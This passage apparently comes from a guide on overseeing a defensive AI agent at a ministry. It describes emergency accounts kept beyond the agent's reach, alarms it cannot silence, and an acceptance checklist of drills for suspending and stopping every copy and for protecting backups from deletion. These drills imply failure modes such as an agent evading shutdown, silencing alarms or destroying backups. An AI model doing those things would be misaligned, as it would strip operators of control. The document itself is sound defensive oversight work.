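The ministry's emergency accounts therefore have to be out of the agent's reach. People should create them and keep the passwords or hardware keys offline in two different places. These accounts would be valuable to a thief, so any use of one should set off an alarm that the agent can't silence. Requiring two people to retrieve a password or key would make theft harder, but both would have to be available even in the middle of the night.

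### An acceptance checklist

An official asked to approve a defensive agent could require evidence for each of the following. The time limits are examples, and each operator should set its own based on how much damage the agent could do in a minute.

| Requirement | Drill or record that verifies it |
|---|---|
| The operator knows everything the agent can do | Record: a list of permissions exported from its accounts in the past 30 days |
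| The version in service is the version that passed | Record: test results with a fingerprint that matches the running model |
| The agent met conditions set in advance | Record: dated conditions, trial results and the names of the people who judged them |
| Forbidden commands fail | Drill: send one with the agent's credentials and confirm that the tool refuses it |
| The cap covers all copies together | Drill: have several copies exceed it at once on test machines |
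| Somebody can suspend the agent at any hour | Record: a duty roster and written grounds for suspension |
| Withdrawal is fast enough | Drill: at night, without warning, time it until the last accepted command; under five minutes |
| Every copy stops | Drill: compare the register with what is still running afterwards |
| Emergency accounts work | Drill: log in with the agent and the usual login servers switched off |
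| Backups are out of reach and usable | Drill: try to delete one with the agent's credentials, then restore a server from it |
| Staff can work without the agent | Record: the report from the latest shift without it, with the faults found and fixed |
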